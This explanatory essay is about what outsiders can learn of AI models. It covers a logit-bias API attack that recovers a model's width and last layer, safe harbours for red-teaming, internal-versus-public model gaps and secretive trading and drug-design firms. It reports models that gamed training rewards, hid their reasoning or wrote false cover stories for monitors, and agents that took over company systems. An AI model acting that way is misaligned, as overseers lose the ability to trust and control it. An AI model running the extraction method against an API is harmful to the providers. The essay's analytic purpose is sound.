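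Commercial APIs didn't show the whole table, typically giving probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, such as the top five. But they also let customers steer a model towards or away from certain words by adding a bonus to any token's score, a feature called logit bias. A customer could give four unlikely tokens a bonus large enough to put them in the top five beside the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bonus gave the four tokens' original scores relative to that token's. Repeating this for a full row of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests, but part of a row is enough if it covers more tokens than the model's width.

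Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 to find that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and about $2 to find that babbage had a width of 2,048. They also recovered each model's entire last layer, up to a mathematical transformation, for $4 and $12. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments and confirmed the widths, but it asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it still sold. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of that width, about 4,096.

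OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several such defenses, including adding noise to the scores and stopping customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request. A developer could also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look as if it had a width of 1,024.

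In 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed logit bias and output probabilities as unsupported on the reasoning models. The same list included ordinary controls over how random the answers are, so protecting secrets may not have been the reason. Customers still lost a clue to the model's size and a cheap way to check whether a product has changed.

### Terms that discourage testing

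A seller can also keep a feature available but forbid some uses of it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. A university group might train a small model on Claude's answers to study how a bias passes from one model to another. The group doesn't plan to sell anything, but its work may look like distillation, and it may not know whether the rule applies.

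Other rules forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which is often how researchers discover that the safeguards don't work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the chatbot company Inflection.

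The paper omits the details of most cases to protect the researchers. In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The company then added penalties for such research to its terms.

The paper relies partly on informal conversations among people who do this work, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. A count of suspensions would also miss these people, who may be the largest group the rules affect.

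Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for reporting flaws, such as keeping the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. So that the company is not the only judge of good faith, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could hear appeals.

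Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a model would lose it. This works less well for distillation, because by the time a company has established that a supposed researcher was working for a rival, the rival may have finished training its model. Anthropic says that fraudsters often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

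Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's biological safeguards across a set of questions. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public might never learn what they found. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it applies only to companies that adopt it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office had already refused researchers an exemption from a law against bypassing technical protections, partly because their main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts.

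The September 2026 advisory recommends that companies give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such changes, but a company can do that only if it knows who they are. Anthropic treats large numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow skill as a sign of distillation, and many benchmarks would also fit that description.

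Suppose a seller has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,500 distillers and 4,950 honest customers, so if flagged accounts receive worse answers, about a third of those affected are honest customers. An independent tester who was wrongly flagged would publish scores that are too low and might never find out why.

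### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. It gave restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

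There is a strong security case for giving defenders the model first, because it gives them a head start. After a model finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and then millions of people have to install it, which can take weeks or months. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can search for the same flaws and need to find only one that a victim hasn't fixed. In June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Claude models have also broken into real systems during tests, which suggests that the danger isn't just marketing.

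Gating also has commercial advantages. A company can watch a few dozen known customers for distillation much more easily than millions of anonymous ones, and rivals can't buy the model to measure it. But Anthropic's next release suggests that copying wasn't its main concern. On June 9 it announced Mythos 5, initially limited to Glasswing customers, and Fable 5, a version of the same model with strong safeguards against misuse. It sold Fable widely to the public, even though rivals could still copy the model's skill at ordinary programming. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable that same month, according to CyberScoop.

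The US government also limited access. Later in June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that a directive had forced Anthropic to suspend both models, and that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Mythos came back first, while Fable was still unavailable. For a time, the government's restrictions meant that only selected customers could use Mythos.

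Anthropic still pairs a restricted model with a public one. Its *Migration guide* states that Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved Glasswing customers, has the same capabilities as Fable 5.1. Anyone can therefore learn a good deal about Mythos by testing Fable, except on subjects that Fable's safeguards cover, such as hacking. This wasn't possible with Mythos Preview.

Approved customers can test more, but they have reasons to keep their findings private. A bank that finds a security flaw in its own software won't publish the details before fixing it. Anthropic chose the first partners because their software was important, which left out most academics who study how models behave. With the 5.2 models, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Some AI safety researchers have complained that Fable's safeguards block harmless experiments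 on small models, while others report no trouble.

### What a firm without customers would still hide

Suppose a trading firm has built a model as capable as Mythos and uses it only on its own computers. Nobody outside the firm can query the model, so the firm doesn't have to worry about distillation through an API. It has no output scores to withdraw, terms of use to enforce or customers to approve.

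A trading firm that keeps its AI in-house would still want to hide its methods from competitors, perhaps even more than a seller does. OpenAI can advertise that its model writes good code without losing its lead, but a trading strategy may stop working once others know about it. The firm therefore has reason to hide what its model can do as well as how it works.

The trading firm would also share Anthropic's security concern. If its model could find flaws in every major operating system, publishing the weights would be just as dangerous, and someone could still steal them. But a seller that limits access for security reasons usually has to tell the customers it turns away why. Software makers everywhere, including those who didn't get access, learned from the announcement of Project Glasswing that AI could now find such flaws. The trading firm could keep the same discovery secret because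 it would have no customers asking for access to its model.

OpenAI's monitoring argument works differently for the trading model. No customer would read the model's reasoning, so the firm would have less incentive to train it to look presentable, and the reasoning might be better evidence of what the model was doing. But with no customers to show the model's outputs to, only the firm's own staff could read that reasoning. The firm also has no customers who could copy those outputs.

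## The gap between the models on sale and the models used inside

Like that trading firm, Anthropic and OpenAI use models internally that no customer can query. Some of these models go on sale within weeks, and others never do. An outsider who tests the best model on sale is therefore testing one slightly behind the frontier, and how much they miss depends on how far ahead the private models are.

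### How long models wait

Companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model, so outsiders usually have to estimate the release lag from other evidence, such as the dates when outside testers became involved. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such dates. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model.

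| Model | Earliest documented use | Available to the public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside testers | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024, by outside testers | May 13, 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026, by most Anthropic staff | Never on general sale; Fable 5 followed on June 9 | About 3.5 months to Fable 5 |
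| GPT-6 Astra | July 19, 2026, a related model in an OpenAI test | Early September 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

Only the row for Mythos Preview starts with wide use inside the company. Testers may get a model later than staff do, or get an unfinished version. OpenAI must also have had the Astra family for some time before July 19, when agents running one of its models took control of some of the company's systems.

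Mythos Preview's release is harder to date. Fortune (2026) revealed on March 26, after a leak, that Anthropic was testing the model. Selected partners got access in April, and in June the public got Fable 5, a version of its successor. The lag was between one and three and a half months, depending on which of these counts as release. If only a public release of Mythos Preview itself counts, the lag never ended.

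Release lags don't seem to have grown since 2022. GPT-4 had the longest lag of the four models, although four models with such rough dates aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Proofs from models nobody can buy

Unreleased models can produce results that become public. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. On September 8, 2026, days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post saying that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents at once, running a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

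A proof is unusually good evidence about a hidden model because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. It establishes a minimum level of ability. But the company decides which successes to publish, and the public doesn't learn how many problems the model failed to solve or how much mathematicians contributed to the proofs. By contrast, anyone with an account can give a model on sale ten problems of their own choosing and count the failures. The proofs also don't show whether the model deceives people or exceeds its permissions.

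### Five points on an index

The closest thing to a measurement of the gap is a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It plots Anthropic's released models beside several unreleased ones that METR identifies only by labels such as "Model 4". An article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), gives some of the scores. Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1.

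These scores are on the AECI, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes as an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinton used the chart to estimate the average gap between late February and late September 2026. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each day, take the score of the best model that most Anthropic employees could use.
2. Subtract the score of the best model that the public could use.
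3. Average the differences over the whole period.

The result is about 5 points. Accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable raises it to 5.4, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

An average doesn't show how much the gap changes over time. Suppose that for 60 days, staff have a model that scores 172 while the public has one that scores 165. The company then releases the better model and has nothing newer for 30 days. The average gap is (60 × 7 + 30 × 0) / 90, or about 4.7 points, although the gap was always either 7 or 0. Anthropic's gap also varied. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

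Small differences like these may be noise, since the chart has wide error bars. Brinton's average could also be too low, because it includes a model only when most employees can use it. A stronger model that a small research team already had would not count.

Dividing the gap by the pace of progress converts it from points into time. Anthropic's models were gaining roughly 15 AECI points a year before the recent speed-up, so five points would have taken about four months. METR estimates that the pace has since risen to about 1.9 times that, or 28.5 points a year, at which five points take just over two months. The two-month figure is the better guide to how long the public had to wait in 2026, since all of Brinton's period falls after the speed-up began in October 2025. The four-month figure expresses the gap in terms of the earlier pace, which people were used to.

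The estimate of the new pace is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, which would make the gap from about 3.6 down to 1.4 months. Including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times, which would make the gap nearly three months.

### Do the two indices share a scale?

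Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale by combining many benchmarks. In simplified form, the method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise as capability overtakes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Adding ten points to every *C* and every *D* would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Two indices built from different benchmarks therefore have the same scale only if someone has lined them up.

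Anthropic's index and Epoch's public index give different scores to two models with the same underlying capabilities. Mythos 5.1 scores 172.5 on Anthropic's index, while Epoch's published figures for Fable 5.1 are 164 and 166. The difference of 6.5 to 8.5 points is larger than the gap Brinton was trying to measure. Fable's safeguards may account for part of it, and the choice of benchmarks for the rest. Subtracting GPT-6 Astra's 166 on the public index from Model 4's 178.6 gives a lead of 12.6 points, but this could be mostly an artefact of the mismatch between the indexes.

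Brinton's estimate avoids this problem because it subtracts one AECI score from another. Converting the difference to months is also reasonably safe. Anthropic's fit to its models through Claude Opus 4.6 gave 13.6 AECI points a year, and dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29, which is 1.9 times 15.3. The public index also rose about 15 points a year after early 2024, so a point seems to be roughly the same size on both indexes, even though their zero points differ.

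Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview, which it kept off general sale, was about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. That leap led to Project Glasswing. For much of 2026, the average gap between the models staff used and those the public could buy was nearly as large, at five points.

### Why the same delay hides more

The gap in capability is the pace of progress multiplied by the release lag. If the lag stays at three months while progress speeds up, outsiders fall further behind in ability even though they wait no longer:

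| Pace | AECI points a year | Time to gain 5 points | Gap after a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 15 | 4 months | 3.8 points |
| METR's estimate, October 2026 | 28.5 | 2.1 months | 7.1 points |
| If the pace doubled again | 57 | 1.1 months | 14.3 points |

To keep the gap at five points, a company would have to halve its release lag every time the pace doubled. That soon becomes hard, because some of the work before release, such as testing safeguards and setting up servers with cloud partners, takes weeks however capable the model is.

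The last row is hypothetical, and there is a reason to doubt it. The pace of OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up could be the same change a year later. If so, the pace might settle at its new level, and the gap would then stay the same size as long as the lag did.

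People also disagree about whether outsiders could have noticed the speed-up from products alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one leap, at Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. nostalgebraist replies, in effect, that Anthropic's trend break is visible in Epoch's public index. Both agree that the models on sale showed Anthropic getting faster. The data on internal models helps distinguish a single leap from a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and only the lasting increase would keep widening the gap between internal and public models.

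### Reasons to release and reasons to stop

Revenue and competition push companies to release their models. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company withheld a model for half a year, a competitor would probably start selling one as good during that time. The company would lose customers, and its secret would no longer be worth much. Even competitors can be a source of revenue, as Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude (Liberty).

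Private use has also become valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, wrote on September 5 that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. He has an obvious interest in praising the product. OpenAI released Astra anyway, which suggests that in September 2026 revenue and competition still mattered more to the company than keeping its head start.

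Patel expects the balance to shift, and there are now some figures for the argument about the extra work of release and the prize for reaching superintelligence first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of the world's use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70 percent of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, but if they are roughly right, paying customers already get less than a third of Anthropic's computing power. Each extra customer uses chips that researchers also want.

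Patel also thinks companies may come to fear the public's reaction. Within a year or two, AI may be able to do some office jobs from start to finish. Each release would then threaten another group of workers and might provoke the government into acting, while the same progress kept in-house would attract less attention. A company would therefore have a reason to withhold even a safe model, because releasing it would inform the public.

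On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases while development continues widens the gap between public and internal models. If internal progress continued at 28.5 AECI points a year, each month of the pause would add about 2.4 points, and a five-point gap would double in a little over two months. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which should slow the gap's growth.

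### Staff who want some models kept inside

The sources who spoke to Mills in November were worried about models more powerful than anything on sale. They described systems that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and had learned to game the rewards used in training. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers would find technical solutions, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

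An intermediate proposal would keep frontier models for internal deployment only. Companies could still sell products built on them for science, mathematics or business, but outside researchers couldn't test the models on anything else.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. In the article, neither spokesperson promises to release the models or to stop using them in-house.

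The sources are more than two dozen anonymous people at two large companies, and they may not be typical of the staff. Their account also doesn't clearly support the remedy some of them favour. If a model deceives its monitors, using it in the company's own research systems is dangerous, because it could influence how the company trains the next model. Patel and Brinton both start from this point.

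### Waiting, releasing, or both

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company would at first have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try its own 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier.

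Patel would make companies wait 90 days after releasing a model to the public before using it to build a successor. Brinton would let companies use only released models in their research and development. This rule covers more than building a successor, but it requires no wait after release.

Mythos shows how differently the rules would work. Most Anthropic staff could use an early version from late February 2026, and Patel treats Fable as the public version of Mythos. If Anthropic had kept to its actual release dates, it could first have used the model to build a successor on these dates:

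| Rule | Earliest use | Could the public use it by then? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Late February | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mid-March | No |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Late April to late May | No |
| Brinton's release rule | June 9 | Yes, from that day |
| Patel's 90 days after release | September 7 | Yes, for 90 days |

Anthropic would have hurried to release the model under either of the last two rules, so those dates are later than the rules would have produced in practice. Fable's suspension in June could have pushed Patel's date back further.

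Amodei's rule would slow companies down without revealing anything to outsiders. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if maintained throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The longer wait would give outsiders about two more months to prepare for automated AI research, but they still couldn't see it coming from the products on sale. Other parts of Amodei's proposal, such as mandatory outside testing, would give them more information.

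Patel's and Brinton's rules aim for visibility, but they apply only to AI research and development. A company could still keep a model to itself indefinitely and use it to prove theorems or trade shares, as long as the model didn't help to build another one.

### Misuse and help to rivals

Releasing a powerful model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before release, but argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the company, where it can be used to build its successor. On this view, the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

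That last step is questionable. Public release requires safeguards that hold up against millions of strangers, some of whom will keep rewording a request until the model complies, while internal use involves a few thousand vetted employees. A model that is honest with its developer but easy for a determined user to manipulate might be fit for research and unfit for sale. Patel's argument is much stronger for the kind of model that Mills's sources described, one that deceives its own monitors, because better protection against hostile users wouldn't fix that.

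AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by Patel's case for taking the smaller risk before the larger one, but doubted that 90 trouble-free days on the market would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for AI research. Customers can't recreate a developer's training systems, so they still wouldn't know what the model would do if it had the power to alter its successor.

Release also gives competitors a model to copy and to use in their own research while the developer has to wait. Patel would apply the rule to the whole industry and suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier machine-learning research. This would protect the developer, but outside researchers could then test the model's skill at chemistry and not its skill at building AI, which is the ability the rule is about. An American law would also not bind companies in China, though Brinton believes the United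 States could keep its lead under a release rule.

Patel accepts that the rule would also be expensive, but counts the delay as a benefit for everyone except the company. A company might respond by releasing a model in name only, for example at $10,000 a question. A workable law would have to specify how many people must be able to use a model, and at what price, before it counts as public.

### Is it the same model?

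Even a prompt, affordable release may not show outsiders what staff are using. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, October 2026) reported a warning from the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies often hadn't put safeguards on the models they ran internally. A company can also use far more computing power on each task than its customers can, so a buyer who questions one copy of a model learns little about what 10,000 copies can do together over several days.

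annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period before full internal use that doesn't require the model to be released. The developer would file with an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights that changes if they do. For a set number of days after that, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. An auditor with access to the company's computers could later check that the version in use matched the one on file.

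The same method could support a release rule. If the hash of the model used for research matched that of the model on sale, the public would know that both had the same weights, though their safeguards and tools might differ. Without such a check, only the company knows which model it is using to build the next one.

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a rule that required a new wait for each one would make ordinary work impossible. annawang would require a new wait only when a version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The rule's effect then depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of two AECI points, Model 2 and the early version of Model 3 might have been exempt, since each was less than two points ahead of the public model of the same date.

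## Companies that build AI to use it and not to sell it

Trading firms were using predictive models to make money decades before anyone sold access to a chatbot, and they had reason not to sell the forecasts, because a forecast can lose value when competitors trade on it. Suppose a share trades at $100.00 on one exchange and $100.20 on another, and a firm using a model to detect such gaps can buy and resell five million shares a year this way. The gap is worth $1 million a year. If the firm sells the forecast to a second firm, competition for the same shares may narrow the gap to five cents, leaving $250,000 a year for the two firms combined. A chatbot that drafts contracts doesn't become less valuable to one customer in this way when another signs up.

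Some trading firms trade only their own money. Others manage money for pension funds and other investors, who see their returns but can't query the model that manages their portfolios. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated two such managers, AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, and its findings record who knew about the faults in their models and when.

### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

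AXA Rosenberg, a money manager in California, let a computer model choose investments with little human involvement. One part of the model valued companies, another estimated risks, and a third, the Optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers made a mistake when they connected a new risk model to the Optimizer. Some risks arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code didn't convert them to the same scale. A program that expects percentages would treat a 15 percent risk written as 0.15 as 0.15 percent, which is a hundred times too small. The error almost removed the risks that many companies share, such as a slump in the oil industry, from the calculation, so the model could put too much of a client's money into one industry.

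| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The faulty code went into use |
| Late June 2009 | An employee found the error and wanted to fix it at once; a senior official told staff to leave it and keep quiet |
| September to early November 2009 | Staff corrected the code without telling some members of the committee that approved the change what it was for |
| Late November 2009 | An employee told the chief executive |
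| March 31, 2010 | The firm told SEC examiners on the day they arrived for an inspection |
| April 15, 2010 | The firm told its clients |

The SEC later identified the official as Barr Rosenberg, who co-founded the firm and created the model (SEC, 2011). Only a small group of trusted employees under him had full access to the code, so even most of the firm's own staff could not fully examine the model.

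Clients learned of the error three years after it began and more than nine months after the firm discovered it. They had complained much earlier about poor returns and about having too much money in particular industries, but the firm blamed market volatility. Claude's users were also right about a fault in August 2025 before Anthropic could confirm it, but a Claude user can repeat a prompt and publish the bad answer. AXA Rosenberg's clients couldn't give the model a made-up portfolio full of oil companies and see whether it detected the risk. They could judge it only by their returns, over a period that included the 2008 financial crisis, when many sound portfolios also lost money.

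The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm repaid them and paid a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither admitted wrongdoing. *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (Stempel, 2011) reported a further settlement with investors. The firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. A firm that expects to lose clients on that scale has a strong motive to hide a fault.

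According to SEC (2012), the two cases were the first the regulator had brought over errors in a quantitative investment model, and a former executive helped the investigators. Earlier models probably also contained costly mistakes that nobody outside the firms heard about.

### Two Sigma's known weakness

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm, knew by March 2019 that staff could change settings in working investment models without review. The firm didn't deal with the problem until August 2023.

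By then, the regulator alleges, one employee had exploited it for 21 months. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses Jian Wu of secretly altering at least 14 models so that they effectively copied other models at the firm. Wu allegedly presented their forecasts as original and earned millions of dollars in extra pay. Copied forecasts are dangerous because a firm may mistake them for independent ones. If it invests $10 million in a share for each model that forecasts a gain, a model and its copy lead it to invest $20 million based on one forecast.

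The public first heard about the tampering from Two Sigma's clients. Hedgeweek's *Quant Two Sigma suspends employee for misconduct causing client losses* describes a letter in which the firm told investors that a researcher's misconduct had caused gains in some portfolios and losses in others. By October 29, newspapers had reported the size of these gains and losses, which Reuters' *Two Sigma tells clients of $620 million in unexpected gains, losses* (2023) repeated. Clients who had gained had no reason to complain, and those who had lost money couldn't easily tell tampering from bad luck.

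The weakness in Two Sigma's models became public in January 2025, nearly six years after employees recognised it. SEC (2025) announced that month that the firm had repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and would pay $90 million in penalties. In InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, the firm said it had reported the issue itself in 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, which included a breach of the whistleblower protection rule.

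After discovering the harm, Two Sigma told its clients much sooner than AXA Rosenberg had. But in both cases, clients depended on the firm to explain what had gone wrong.

### How a lawsuit exposed a trading strategy

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, trades mainly with its own money, so it has no comparable group of investors to inform when something goes wrong. One of its strategies became public because the firm tried to protect it.

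In April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, for allegedly taking a secret trading strategy. Reporters learned from a hearing that the strategy involved options in India. SEBI, India's market regulator, says these press reports led it to examine Jane Street's trading there. In July 2025 it accused four Jane Street entities of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 (Kansal, 2025, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*). The entities allegedly pushed the index one way by trading the shares, while holding much larger options positions that profited when it moved back.

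Jane Street disputes this. It deposited the 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $570 million) that the regulator called unlawful gains, and in September 2025 it appealed, alleging bias, according to TradingHub's *An Analysis of SEBI’s Jane Street Order (Part 1)*.

Two and a half years passed between the first disputed trades and the order. The regulator could reconstruct what Jane Street had bought and sold because exchanges record every trade. But those records don't show whether or how a model helped choose the trades.

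### What outsiders know about the computers

XTX Markets, a London trading firm with 300 employees, is more open about how much computing hardware it has. It says it has over 25,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage. It uses this hardware to forecast the prices of over 53,000 shares, currencies and other financial instruments, and trades about $250 billion a day.

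The figures help XTX hire. McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, tells job seekers that more computing power makes an employer more interesting. McMurray built the ranking from firms' websites and job advertisements, which vary in how much they disclose. Hudson River Trading says only that its clusters are larger than those of most national laboratories, and Citadel Securities doesn't say how many GPUs it has.

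Even XTX Markets' numbers are rough. An earlier press release from the company also gave "over 25,000 GPUs", but only 650 petabytes of storage, about two-thirds of the current figure. The number of GPUs may have grown too without any change in the wording, and a count doesn't measure how powerful each GPU is.

Outsiders can partly check a firm's claimed GPU count against its data centres. ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026) reported on November 26 that XTX had opened a 22.5-megawatt data centre in Finland and moved its computing and storage systems there. If each GPU needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site could run about 22,500 GPUs, which is close to the firm's claim. Datacenter Dynamics' *XTX Markets to build data center campus in Kajaani, Finland* had already inferred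 from a job listing that XTX had equipment in more than 50 data centres.

A firm that sells no AI still has to buy chips, electricity and cloud services, and its suppliers may want to advertise the sale. CoreWeave (2026) announced in April that Jane Street would spend about $6 billion on its cloud service, and praised its large customer as a firm that "operates like a frontier lab". A later contract with the cloud company Crusoe raised the reported total to $19 billion, according to McMurray. Jane Street's results are more private. The public learned of its $39.6 billion in trading revenue for 2025 from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

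Outsiders therefore know something about what trading firms put into their AI but very little about what it can do. By contrast, anyone can test OpenAI's models, but their size is secret.

Outsiders can't learn what kind of AI a firm has built from its spending either. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* quotes Jane Street's Ron Minsky saying that some strategies require a response in under 100 nanoseconds. A large language model might take a million times as long, so it would probably be useful only for slower trades. McMurray says that trading firms also train their own language models to help find signals in messy data such as satellite images. An outsider who sees a $6 billion contract can't tell how much of it pays for narrow price forecasting and how much for a model that could do other work.

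### Isomorphic Labs: results without the method

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Google DeepMind, uses AI to design drugs. In 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code. Scientists protested, and six months later DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use only.

Isomorphic Labs has kept its next system, a drug design engine called IsoDDE, even more secret. On February 10, 2026, the company published a 27-page technical report that gives results, including predictions of how possible drugs bind to proteins, but doesn't explain how to build the system. Scientific American called the engine a major advance but reported that scientists who build open tools were "left guessing" how to match it. In its announcement, the company said it was previewing only "a subset" of what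 the engine could do.

Isomorphic Labs didn't have to publish anything, but it needed money and partners. Three months later, it announced that it had raised $2.1 billion to develop the engine and its own drugs (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The report may have helped persuade investors, though they could have examined the engine privately.

Outsiders can't submit a protein to IsoDDE and see whether the model gets it wrong. The company could let them judge the model's ability without selling access by entering it in a blind protein-prediction contest such as CASP, where the first two versions of AlphaFold performed well. The organisers choose proteins whose measured structures aren't yet public, then compare the entrants' predictions with those structures. This would test the model on problems the company didn't choose, although only on the kind of problem the contest sets.

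### What a buyer can infer from the product

Isomorphic also works for other drug companies. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis to look for molecules against targets they chose. The two companies agreed to pay $82.5 million up front and up to nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeds. They are paying for molecules and research, and Isomorphic keeps the AI it uses to do the work.

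A partner can test a molecule in the laboratory, but success there reveals less about the model than it seems to. Suppose two suppliers each deliver eight working molecules:

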